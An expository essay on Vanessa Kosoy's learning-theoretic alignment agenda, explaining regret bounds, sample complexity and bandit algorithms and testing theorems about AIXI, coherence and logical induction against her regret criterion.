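# Regret bounds and learnability results as a measure of progress in AI alignment theory

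## Regret, sample complexity and learnability

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Vanessa Kosoy set it out in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which gives its goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Few people work on it full time. It is based at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which had a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel, when Kosoy applied for money to hire a third researcher. The application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, put the past year's spending at about 400,000 US dollars. The newest paper, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), lists both authors as affiliated with CORAL and Kosoy also with the Technion in Haifa.

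Kosoy's test of progress is that a theorem should guarantee good performance for an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment. The guarantee is usually a bound on regret, the reward that the agent forgoes because it has to learn. Does this test pick out the theorems that matter for alignment, and does it do so better than the study of idealized reasoners, meaning agents or predictors with perfect or unbounded reasoning? The terminology comes almost entirely from ordinary learning theory, and Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* recommends the standard textbooks on bandits, statistical learning and reinforcement learning to newcomers.

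### Agents, environments and hypotheses

In each round, an agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number on a bounded scale such as 0 to 1. The agent's *policy* is a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each available action. An *environment* is a function that takes the history, including the latest action, and gives a probability to each possible observation. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an expository post on the agenda's theorems, uses the same definitions with losses in place of rewards, which changes only the sign.

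Most proofs need more structure than this. In a *Markov decision process*, the environment has a set of states, the agent sees the current state, and the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on that state and the action. If the agent sees only some signal of the state, the process is partially observed. The simplest case, called a *bandit* after the slang term for a slot machine, has a single state, so the reward depends only on the current action. Actions in a bandit are also called arms. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, describe a bandit as a game between a learner and an environment over a number of rounds, called the *horizon*.

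The learner does not know which environment it faces. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of environments it must handle, and a *prior* assigns each of them a probability before the learner sees any data. Bayes' rule updates the prior to a *posterior* as observations come in. A learning problem is *realizable* if the true environment belongs to the hypothesis class and *nonrealizable* otherwise. For example, the problem is nonrealizable if the learner's class contains only bandits but its opponent remembers earlier moves and reacts to them.

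### Regret over a fixed horizon

Let V be the best average reward per round that any policy could achieve in the true environment, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards that the learner receives. Its cumulative regret over T rounds is

R(T) = T × V − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where E is the expectation over chance in the environment and in the learner's own choices. The benchmark is an agent that knew the true environment from the start. In a bandit, V is the mean payoff of the best arm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, rewrite the formula in a form that is easier to use: for each arm, multiply the gap between its mean and the best mean by the expected number of times the learner plays it, then add up.

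Suppose two options give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and the horizon is 10,000 rounds. An agent that knew the better option would expect a total reward of 6,000. Each play of the worse option adds 0.2 to the expected regret, so a learner that always plays it has a regret of 2,000. A learner that instead tries each option 500 times, then keeps whichever gave more reward, has a regret of about 100. Nearly all of this comes from the 500 trials of the worse option, because the chance of keeping the wrong option is at most about two in a billion by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their means.

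The learner could have used fewer trials. Trying each option 50 times adds only 10 to the regret, but the learner then picks the wrong option about 2% of the time, a mistake that adds 1,980 over the remaining rounds. The expected regret is therefore a little above 50. With 10 tries each, the learner picks the wrong option nearly a fifth of the time, and the expected regret rises to about 370. Regret thus combines both sides of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in one number. These figures all apply to a single pair of options, though. If one option always gives a reward and the other never does, trying each 500 times produces a regret of 500. A regret bound for a class has to cover every pair in it.

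When regret grows more slowly than T, the ratio R(T)/T goes to zero, and the agent learns in the sense that its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the truth from the start. An agent that repeats the same mistake in a fixed share of its rounds has regret proportional to T.

The limit alone doesn't determine how quickly the average shortfall approaches zero. Regret of T/ln T is sublinear, but the average shortfall is then 1/ln T, which takes e¹⁰⁰ rounds, a 44-digit number, to fall to 0.01. Regret of √T gives an average shortfall of 1/√T, which reaches 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. The number of rounds needed to reach a given shortfall can therefore be calculated from the rate and the constant in front of it.

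The square root comes from chance, which moves the average of T payoffs by roughly 1/√T. A learner therefore cannot reliably tell apart two arms whose means differ by that little. If it plays the worse one half the time, it loses T/2 × 1/√T, or half of √T. Kosoy and Pathak extend a known lower bound of this order from bandits with linear payoffs to their own setting. For a fixed gap between the arms, a learner can keep regret to the order of log T, but a guarantee that must hold for every gap can only be of order √T.

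Regret rates also matter for computational efficiency. Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and keeps its regret below T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α above zero. If they required only sublinear regret, the time limit would exclude almost nothing. A learner that needs exponential time could still learn in the limit, though extremely late, by putting off its slow calculations until it had so much data that the running time was polynomial in the amount of data.

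### Discounting and learnable classes

An agent with no fixed horizon needs another way to compare totals. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which weights later rewards less. The value of a policy is then

U = (1 − γ) × E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

and its regret is the largest U that any policy achieves in that environment minus its own U. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value on the same scale as a single reward, and 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective lifespan: 100 rounds for γ = 0.99, 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. The first fifty rounds carry about 40% of the total weight in the former case and about 0.5% in the latter. As γ approaches 1, therefore, a given amount of exploration costs next to nothing.

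A hypothesis class is *learnable* if a single family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that tends to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. The policies cannot depend on the environment, because the learner does not know which one it is in. Over a finite horizon, learnability requires a single learner whose average regret R(T)/T goes to zero in every environment of the class as T grows.

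Every class of bandits is learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof for finite classes. The agent plays whichever action has the best average reward so far and tries the others less and less often. Because the averages converge to the true means by the law of large numbers, and the experiments take up a vanishing share of the agent's time, it eventually plays the best action nearly always. A further theorem extends the result to countable classes, since a countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. Partially observed processes with finitely many states also form a learnable class, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other. This condition excludes traps, which are mistakes an agent can never recover from.

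### Guarantees on average and for every hypothesis

*Bayesian regret* is the average of an agent's regret across environments, weighted by each environment's prior probability. A bound on it limits regret only on average. A stronger guarantee, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls frequentist, bounds regret in each environment of the class separately. Kosoy equates this guarantee with learning, reasoning that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact.

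If the class is countable and the prior gives every hypothesis positive weight, then Bayesian regret goes to zero exactly when the regret in every environment does. Regret is never negative, so a hypothesis with prior weight w cannot have a regret larger than the Bayesian regret divided by w. At any finite time, however, this bound may be too weak to be useful. Suppose the discounted Bayesian regret has fallen to 0.001 and the true hypothesis is one of 2²⁰ equally likely ones. The bound on the regret in the true environment is then about 1,049, but the worst possible regret is 1, so the agent could still be failing completely there.

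*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) gives a version that also works for uncountable classes. By Markov's inequality, if the Bayesian regret is at most g, then environments with regret above 100g have a combined prior probability of at most 1%. This gives no guarantee for the environments in that 1%. If the agent's prior is mistaken, but no set of environments is more than ten times as probable as that prior implies, the expected regret is at most ten times the Bayesian regret under that prior. In symmetric problems, Bayesian and worst-case guarantees coincide. In Russo and Van Roy's example, rewards depend linearly on an unknown direction, and all directions are equally likely. Posterior sampling, an algorithm they analyse, has the same regret whichever direction is the true one, so its average regret equals its worst-case regret.

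The *Bayes-optimal* policy has the smallest possible Bayesian regret. It learns any countable class that is learnable, provided the prior gives every member of the class nonzero probability. Finding this policy is usually computationally intractable, so most regret bounds concern algorithms that perform well but aren't optimal.

### Sample complexity

*Sample complexity* measures how much data a learner needs, without counting the mistakes it makes while learning. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) covers the standard case of classification. The learner receives m examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution and labelled by an unknown rule from a given class. It returns a hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. The sample complexity is the smallest m that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability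 at least 1 − δ, for every distribution and every rule in the class. A learner that meets this standard is "probably approximately correct", which gives PAC learning its name.

For a finite class H in the realizable case, it is enough to return any hypothesis that fits all the data, once the number of examples reaches

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A hypothesis with error above ε labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

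For a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses (about a million), an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Their sum divided by the error, 0.01, gives about 1,850 examples. Squaring the size of the class, to 2⁴⁰, raises this only to about 3,230, because the number of examples depends on the logarithm of the class size, which is in effect the number of bits needed to name a hypothesis. Halving the error, by contrast, doubles the number of examples.

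All of this assumes that some hypothesis in the class labels every example correctly. Without that assumption, no learner can guarantee a small error, so Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David instead ask for an error within ε of the lowest that any hypothesis in the class achieves. Learning theorists call this standard *agnostic*. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian regret also uses a benchmark, but a different one: the worst-case reward that a true but partial description of the environment guarantees.

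### Optimism and posterior sampling

A large share of the known regret bounds for bandits come from two methods. *Optimism in the face of uncertainty* means that the learner acts as if the most favourable environment still plausible given the data were the true one. For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, it takes each arm's average reward, adds a bonus of √(α ln t / (2N)), and plays the arm with the highest total. Here t is the current round, N is the number of times the learner has played the arm, and α is a constant above 2. The learner either earns a high reward or finds out that its estimate was too high. With high probability, the optimistic estimate of the best arm is at least its true mean, and the chosen arm's estimate is at least as high. The loss in that round is then at most the amount by which the learner overestimated the arm it played, and each further play of that arm shrinks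 the bonus. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi derive a regret of at most 2α ln T / Δ + α/(α − 2) for each inferior arm with gap Δ. For the options that give a reward with probability 0.6 and 0.4, over 10,000 rounds and with α = 3, the bound is about 280. That is more than the 100 of the fixed rule with 500 trials, but the learner adjusts its trials to the gap without knowing it in advance. Kosoy and Pathak build their algorithm on the same principle.

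*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, dates from 1933 and uses randomness in place of the bonus. In each round the learner draws one environment at random from its posterior, plays the action that would be best there, and updates the posterior on the result. It therefore chooses each action with exactly the probability it assigns to that action being the best. Russo and Van Roy use this fact to extend the analysis of optimism to posterior sampling. Given the history, the chosen action and the truly best action have the same probability distribution, so any optimistic estimate has the same expected value for both, and the regret splits into the same two parts as before. The learner never computes this estimate, which appears only in the proof, so the analysis can use the best one available. For K arms with payoffs between 0 and 1, and any prior, they obtain a Bayesian regret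 of at most 2 min(K, T) + 4√(KT(2 + 6 ln T)). The constants are so large that with two arms and 10,000 rounds the bound is about 4,300, over twice what a learner would lose by always choosing the worse of the 0.6 and 0.4 options. At a million rounds it is about 52,000, or 0.05 per round, against a loss of 0.2 per round from always choosing the worse option.

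## The argument that alignment theorems should be guarantees for learners

Kosoy argued for the regret criterion in her original statement of the agenda in 2018 and again in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She doesn't present her reasons as a single argument, but together they come to five premises:

1. Experiments alone do not show how results carry over to new domains, scales and designs, so alignment needs a mathematical theory of agents.
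2. An agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so learning is a frequentist guarantee.
3. We live in one universe, and an agent that does well on average over many possible universes may still do badly in ours.
4. Human intelligence evolved in one setting and turned out to work in very different ones, which hints that intelligent agents satisfy some guarantee of this kind.
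5. Whether an AI can learn human values in time depends on how much data it needs, which is a question of sample complexity.

### Experiments and theory

Kosoy's theory is about agents because she wants to prevent a catastrophe caused by an AI that models the world in detail and uses those models to plan for goals people don't share. In 2018 she warned that humanity might get only one attempt at building such a system safely, which would leave little evidence for the crucial assumptions. Experiments on weaker systems would help only if a theory explained which findings carry over. She still wanted as much testing as possible, as a last defence against errors in the analysis. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that theory and experiment together can support extrapolation even when the theory needs measurements to produce numbers.

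*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar gap, in which a model does well on its training loss but acts unsafely in another setting, perhaps because the inputs have shifted, an adversary has supplied a worst-case prompt or human oversight has failed. Standard learning theory doesn't close this gap by itself. A PAC guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data. A regret bound covers every environment in the hypothesis class, including those where the agent's actions change what it sees next, but not environments outside it.

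Kosoy compares the role of proof in alignment to its role in cryptography. A proof that a design is aligned holds within a mathematical model, so someone still has to check the model's assumptions against the real system, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user who picks a birthday as a password. She still prefers this to a chain of informal steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an assumption. She also expects the theory to supply useful concepts for informal reasoning, as thermodynamics gave engine designers the concepts of heat, work and entropy. Petillo makes a related case for precision in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* (2023), arguing that when people discuss an AI's goals loosely, their disagreements become a clash of intuitions.

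These are good reasons to want a theory, but they don't single out regret bounds. AISI wants to understand how training dynamics and inductive biases shape generalization. That calls for a theory of how networks train, and such a theory might support extrapolation without any performance guarantee for agents. Kosoy herself accepts that a rigorous theory of deep learning could be another path to part of what she wants. She gives it low priority because academics already work on it and breakthroughs could speed up AI capabilities.

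Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her programme will lead to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether it will do so in time. One reader, in a review attached to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, rates safety research in the AIXI setting, an idealized agent that the next section describes, below agendas that rely on automating research. Another asks what the automated researchers would work on, and suggests the problems on Kosoy's list. This would make the two approaches compatible, but it assumes that AI systems can do reliable theoretical work before the danger arises.

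### What counts as having learned

Kosoy's definition of learning is too broad when applied to a single fact. In the previous section's example, two options give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that always plays the first option behaves optimally if that option is the better one, yet it has learned nothing. Under Kosoy's fuller formulation, an agent learns which of a set of hypotheses is true if it converges to optimal behaviour whichever of them is true. This agent does not meet that condition, because it keeps playing the first option even when the second is better.

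How much a guarantee establishes therefore depends on how broad the class of environments is. Kosoy pointed out in the online discussion of her 2018 statement that a class with only one environment is trivially learnable, by the policy that is optimal there. A frequentist guarantee for a narrow class may describe only a well-designed policy that does no learning.

The definition also ties knowledge to reward. If the same actions are optimal under two hypotheses in every situation, an agent can have zero regret without ever telling them apart, and it can hold a false belief indefinitely as long as the belief never lowers its reward. Someone who defined learning as accurate prediction would look for different theorems. Kosoy's choice follows from her definition of intelligence as the ability to make choices that effectively promote one's goals in an environment that is not entirely known.

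A commenter in the 2018 discussion objected that people avoid disasters by thinking as well as by learning. The commenter's example was CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Dealing with them took scientific and policy knowledge that no one could have found out alone in a lifetime. The commenter added that people may learn the principles of good thinking, but that those principles then generalize better than learning theory can prove. Kosoy replied that by "learning" she means only that the true environment is unknown at the start. She assumes nothing about how the algorithm works internally, so an agent that reasons from chemistry to a prediction about the atmosphere is also a learner.

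Kosoy's reply settles what the word covers, but not whether existing bounds capture how well good reasoners do. In her 2018 statement, she had already complained that most known regret bounds describe trial and error, requiring experience that lasts many times longer than the environment takes to reset or settle into its long-run behaviour. A learner with a model of the world should be able to extrapolate without waiting for a full cycle of responses, and people expect a superintelligent AI to succeed at some decisive tasks on its first try. A guarantee that described such an agent would have to be far stronger than most textbook guarantees.

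### One universe and many

A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average across possible universes. Kosoy asks why such an agent should do especially well in the universe we live in, and why the algorithms that do well here should be Bayes-optimal. She noted in 2018 that people who worry about an unaligned AI fear that it would probably kill them in this universe, not just in counterfactual ones.

Her main example is an agent with what she calls Bayesian paranoia. The agent earns a reward of 0.90 per round while it keeps its left arm down. It assigns 10% probability to the hypothesis that lifting the arm sends it to hell, where the reward is 0 forever, and 90% to the hypothesis that lifting the arm raises its reward to 0.95. Lifting the arm therefore has an expected reward of only 0.855 per round, so the Bayes-optimal agent never does it. If there is no hell, the agent forgoes 0.05 per round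 and never finds out.

The example shows that a Bayes-optimal agent can fail permanently in the true world. No frequentist guarantee exists here either, because no policy has low regret under both hypotheses. An agent that lifts its arm to find out has a regret of 0.90 per round if hell is real. To get a guarantee, the theorist has to exclude one of the hypotheses, which is the source of the dispute over irreversible choices. Where the Bayes-optimal agent does learn the class, the single-universe argument concerns only how fast it learns. Speed still matters because a low average regret is compatible with complete failure in the one environment that is real.

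A commenter proposed doing without broad guarantees. Suppose there is a simple agent design that takes a prior as input, and that an animal with this design does well in our world when given some simple prior. Animals evolve with many different priors, and those with good ones survive. The survivors do well here even though their design guarantees good performance only on average. On this view, the theorist's job is to find a good prior. The commenter thought learning theory might help with the search, but did not expect it to directly produce an algorithm that anyone would want to trust with big decisions.

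Kosoy answered that if an intelligent agent works well in our world only by coincidence, the formalism has left out part of what intelligence is. Natural selection explains why an animal has a good prior, if a simple one exists, but not why a simple prior that works in our universe exists at all. This became the remaining question in the exchange. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing the laws of physics, if they are simple enough, and deduce everything else. No similar argument covers an agent with limited computing power, which can't use the equations for particles to work out which berries are poisonous. There must be something about our world that makes it useful to have simple models that need little computing power.

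Kosoy conjectured that evolution gives its products a good lossy compression of physics. The prior has to be simple, or evolution would be unlikely to find it, and it has to give the true environment a high probability. It also has to be approximately learnable, or that high probability would not lead to good performance. The commenter also wanted an assumption about the environment that would let thinking generalize, and suggested assuming that physical laws are the same throughout space and time.

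The two positions are closer than they seem. Anyone who explains the success of simple priors by a feature of our world, such as uniform physical laws, still has to show that an agent with limited computing power does well in worlds with that feature. A theorem showing this would be a guarantee for a class of environments. The need for an explanation therefore supports guarantees for worlds enough like ours, but it gives much less support to a guarantee for nearly all environments, the kind that Kosoy's 2018 remarks about intelligence sometimes suggest.

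Kosoy had another reason not to settle for Bayes-optimality. In 2018 she suspected, but had not proved, that agents can approximate it with a feasible amount of computation only for certain learnable classes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* supports part of this suspicion with a hardness result. When irreversible transitions are possible, even approximating Bayes-optimal behaviour is NP-hard, and this holds with only a handful of deterministic hypotheses. No one knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

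### A simple core or a collection of tricks

Evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and running away from lions, but humans can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that a frequentist guarantee is a key property of intelligent agents. In 2018 she also took it as evidence that simple mathematical principles might be enough to build a strong AI.

One reader took the human brain as evidence against this, since it looks like an enormous kludge that evolution put together by trial and error. Kosoy agreed that evolution worked by trial and error, but replied that no one really knows how the brain works. She said it may contain a simple mathematical core, implemented inefficiently and with bugs, surrounded by a lot of legacy code.

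She then compared the view that a simple algorithm can solve any problem in some very broad domain with the view that intelligence is a large number of unrelated algorithms, each fitted to its own problem. If the first view is right, trial and error on a few ancestral tasks has a reasonable chance of finding the general algorithm, because simple algorithms are easier to find. If the second is right, it produces abilities that work on those tasks and almost nowhere else. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of getting an animal that can also build rockets is 10% on the first view and one in a million on the second. Someone who starts out 99% confident in the second view should then become 99.9% confident in the first after learning that such an animal exists.

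The calculation depends on there being only two views. A further comment proposed a third view, that intelligence consists of many innovations, each making an agent slightly more effective across a fairly broad range of tasks. Such an agent could also go from gathering berries to building rockets, so human success does little to decide between this view and a simple core. The comment compared intelligence to the human body, which has no simple core for handling objects but has many features that help with a wide range of physical tasks.

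Kosoy answered that the body does have a simple core: a spine, two arms and two legs with joints in the middle, and fingers. She thought this core was probably enough for nearly everything people can do with their hands, and that the remaining details make the body more efficient. She found the many-innovations view plausible, but thought only a few of the innovations would affect qualitative measures of performance, such as running time up to a polynomial or regret up to logarithmic factors.

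She may well be right on such measures, but they are coarse. The posterior-sampling bound in the previous section, for instance, has the right order of growth but is useless for two arms at 10,000 rounds. An innovation that only improves the constant could determine whether an agent learns within its lifetime. Constants also matter for Kosoy's long-term aim, a quantitative theory of risk with estimates such as the probability that an AI will be misaligned.

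Rockets are also weaker evidence of what an individual brain can learn than they first appear, since thousands of people built them with knowledge from many generations. Kosoy had suggested that human history roughly resembles reinforcement learning in which each life is one episode. A commenter objected that people would then be born with earlier generations' knowledge, whereas history works through model building and communication between generations. Kosoy replied that this was too literal a reading, because people acquire earlier knowledge through a protocol that is much easier than rediscovery, and her comparison concerned only the form of the performance guarantee. On her reading, however, at least part of the guarantee applies to humanity as a whole. An individual brain can still learn to program from a few years of teaching, and programming is very different from gathering berries.

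Kosoy was more confident that intelligence has a useful mathematical theory than that simple principles suffice to build a strong AI, and she hoped such a theory would settle whether they do. A regret bound describes how an agent performs, not its internal structure, so an agent made of many unrelated tricks could satisfy one. Proving that it does would be the hard part, because proofs rely on structure and such an agent has little of it.

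### Learning human values in time

To learn people's values, an AI needs to get enough information within a practical time frame. This premise applies to any proposal in which an AI starts out uncertain about what people want, and it doesn't depend on evolution or on what intelligence is.

Suppose, for illustration, that specifying a person's values takes 10,000 bits, and that the AI learns them from the person's verdicts on randomly chosen situations. By the sample-complexity formula from the previous section, about 694,000 verdicts are enough for an error of 1% with 99% confidence. At one a minute for eight hours a day, that would take nearly four years without a day off. If the AI could instead choose questions that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities, 10,000 answers would be enough, which would take about three weeks. Whether such questions exist depends on the hypothesis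 class, and a theory of sample complexity should provide a way to find out.

More data does not always help. In Kosoy's 2018 example, a man declines to play Garry Kasparov at chess for a $100 stake. An AI that might beat Kasparov cannot tell from the refusal whether the man expects to lose, doesn't want more money or thinks playing chess is wrong. Seeing him refuse a thousand times would leave the same possibilities open. A reward signal may also carry almost no relevant information if the goal lies far in the future, until the AI has reached it.

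This is the most secure of the five premises, but it supports a conditional conclusion. A bound on the number of verdicts is informative only if the person's real values are among the hypotheses and the verdicts reflect those values, and neither condition follows from learning theory.

### The strong and the weak form

Under a strong form of the regret criterion, only guarantees for learning agents would count as progress in alignment theory. Under a weak form, a finished theory would have to include such guarantees but might also need other theorems.

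Some of Kosoy's wording in 2018 suggests the strong form. She wrote that proving alignment guarantees means proving appropriate regret bounds, and she hoped that one such bound would be a rigorous definition of intelligence. But she also left room for other types of guarantee, and she presented a regret bound as an alignment guarantee only to some extent and only if the reward function is itself aligned. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she also asks for guarantees about several agents, for instance that they converge to a particular solution concept from game theory.

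The same work lists five key problems, three of which are not about regret. Value ontology is the problem of agents that care about things they don't observe, such as the number of people with malaria. Cartesian privilege is the tendency of agents like AIXI to describe the universe from their own viewpoint. They judge a hypothesis by how simply it predicts their own observations, whereas physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields. Descriptive agent theory asks which real systems are agents and what their goals are. A naive answer fails because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour.

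Value ontology also shows why a regret bound can be true without guaranteeing the outcome we want. Suppose treatment A cures malaria in one possible world and treatment B cures it in another, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent never observes who recovers. If the theorist replaces the unobserved outcome with its expected value, treatment A is worth 0.6 and treatment B 0.4, so an agent that always chooses A has zero regret, even though it cures no one in the second world. Kosoy argues more generally that this kind of averaging mixes different possible universes, while a frequentist guarantee is supposed to be about a particular one. Theorists have to work out what the utility function should be about before they can prove the right bound.

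Kosoy also defends a much wider standard of relevance than the strong form allows. She argues that any fundamental question about intelligent agency matters for alignment. An AI that lacks some aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity, and an AI that has it without its designers understanding why is probably unaligned, since alignment is a small target. Both steps are only probable, as she says, and the first assumes that humanity needs a powerful AI to protect it. But someone who accepts the argument cannot dismiss a theorem just because it contains no regret bound.

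Coherence theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, derive expected-utility maximization from a few assumptions about rational preference, and they give no guarantees for agents that have to learn. Kosoy counts them as evidence that expected utility is a useful model, but she gives more weight to the body of theory built on it, including game theory, control theory and reinforcement learning. She judges a theory by whether it is rich, explains things, connects with other knowledge and is useful in practice.

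She therefore defends the weak form, which also needs fewer of the premises. In 2018 she considered what would follow if theorists stopped treating regret bounds as part of the definition of intelligence and settled for approximate Bayes-optimality. She wrote that regret bounds would still be useful for guaranteeing that human knowledge and values reach the AI. Even if the arguments from a single universe and from human evolution both failed, an alignment theory would still have to specify what an AI can learn about people and how quickly.

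The weak form is harder to apply to unfinished work. In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AI safety*, Kosoy describes her method as simplifying a problem as far as necessary while keeping some of its core difficulty, solving it, and then relaxing the assumptions. One of her early models of learning from a human assumes that the person's most likely action is always the best one. A later model assumes only that the person sometimes takes the best action and never falls into a trap. A theorem in such a series can be a regret bound and still rest on assumptions that are far from true of real people, so its value depends partly on whether the next assumption can be relaxed.

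Regret bounds can also be used to test a mathematical framework. Kosoy's master's thesis analyzes regret for an infra-Bayesian version of bandits with linear rewards, and she says this work strengthens confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach. However, a bandit has only one state, so such a bound cannot show that the framework works for agents that have to plan ahead.

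## Theorems about idealized reasoners put to the same test

Four questions turn the regret criterion into a test for any theorem:

1. Does the theorem concern an agent that has to learn which environment it is in?
2. Does it bound the reward that the agent obtains, and not only the accuracy of its beliefs?
3. Does it give a rate, so that someone could calculate how much experience is enough?
4. Could a computer run the agent?

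Kosoy has not published this list, but each question follows from something she asks for. For the main theorem of Kosoy and Pathak, the answer to all four questions is yes. Their learner faces a bandit that its hypotheses describe only in part, runs in polynomial time and keeps its regret to about √T. Each of the best-known theorems about idealized reasoners fails at least one of the questions, but they fail different ones.

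### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a model of an ideally intelligent agent. It starts with a prior over every environment that a computer program can generate. If the shortest program for an environment ν has K(ν) bits, its weight is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weighted sum of all the environments,

ξ = Σ w(ν) × ν,

predicts what the agent will observe after any sequence of actions. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes AIXI as its starting point because it combines Bayesian updating, a preference for simple hypotheses and planning in one definition.

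Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of how much reward its own policy will earn converges to the true value. But AIXI may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because a predictor with a prior of this kind makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of bits, and switching languages changes that number only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no comparable guarantee against a bad choice of language.

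Their main construction extends the previous section's paranoid agent. It starts with any computable policy π, such as never moving, and an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. The new prior puts a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, with ε small, so every environment in the class still has a positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence shifts its belief between them. With ε = 0.1, the probability of ν stays at 1/1.1, about 0.91. Since rewards are at most 1, a deviation has an expected value of at most about 0.09 per round. The agent therefore sticks to π as long as it expects π to yield more than 0.1 per round.

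An agent with such a prior can do very badly. In a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 per round. AIXI with the matching prior earns the same, which is less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. In a bandit, an agent with such a prior can stay forever on any arm with an expected reward above zero.

Two older results in AIXI's favour also lose their force. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward under ξ, which gives AIXI the highest possible score by construction. But under a suitable choice of language, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this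 property. For any two policies that differ, some computable environment gives the first a reward of 1 at every step after they diverge and the second a reward of 0.

So AIXI's reward is guaranteed only on average over its own prior. There is a bound on the total error of its predictions along the path it takes, but no such bound for its rewards. No computer could run AIXI, and making the agent computable doesn't remove the problem with priors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a variant with limits on program length and running time, from taking any action.

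Leike and Hutter mention one favourable class, the ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any state. If the agent also looks ever further ahead, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best possible value in every environment of the class. This guarantee is frequentist but gives no rate of convergence. It suggests that AIXI's trouble comes less from being Bayesian than from the enormous class of environments it has to handle.

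### Coherence theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is about an agent that compares lotteries, each of which yields various outcomes with known probabilities. They assume that the agent can rank any two lotteries and that its ranking is transitive. They also assume that a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. It follows that there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly when

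E_A[u] > E_B[u].

The function is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

The agent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to learn, because the lotteries come with their probabilities. Leonard Savage's later theorem derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences too, but it doesn't require those probabilities to be reasonable. An AIXI that sits still forever because it expects hell if it moves is maximizing expected reward, so it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions.

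For this theorem, the answer to the first three questions is no and the fourth remains open. It still has a place in the foundations of the theory and matters to anyone who wants regret bounds, because regret is a difference between two expected rewards and someone has to justify measuring performance that way. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that critics who attack single assumptions miss the point, because nobody should expect a conclusive proof that expected utility is philosophically correct.

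### Logical induction

A mathematician can be fairly confident in a conjecture before anyone proves it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a standard for such confidence, which they called logical induction. It treats each mathematical sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, and the reasoner's probabilities as the share prices. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences, and traders buy and sell. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

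Garrabrant and his colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this standard and showed that the standard implies many other properties. Suppose a simple program lists theorems faster than the theorem prover can prove them. If the market kept pricing them at 0.90, a trader could buy each one and gain ten cents every time, without limit. Because no trader can do this, the prices must approach 1, even before the theorems are proved.

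A logical inductor does learn, but about mathematics rather than an environment that its actions affect. Its guarantee limits how much traders can profit from its prices, but does not bound the reward of an agent that acts on those prices. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use.

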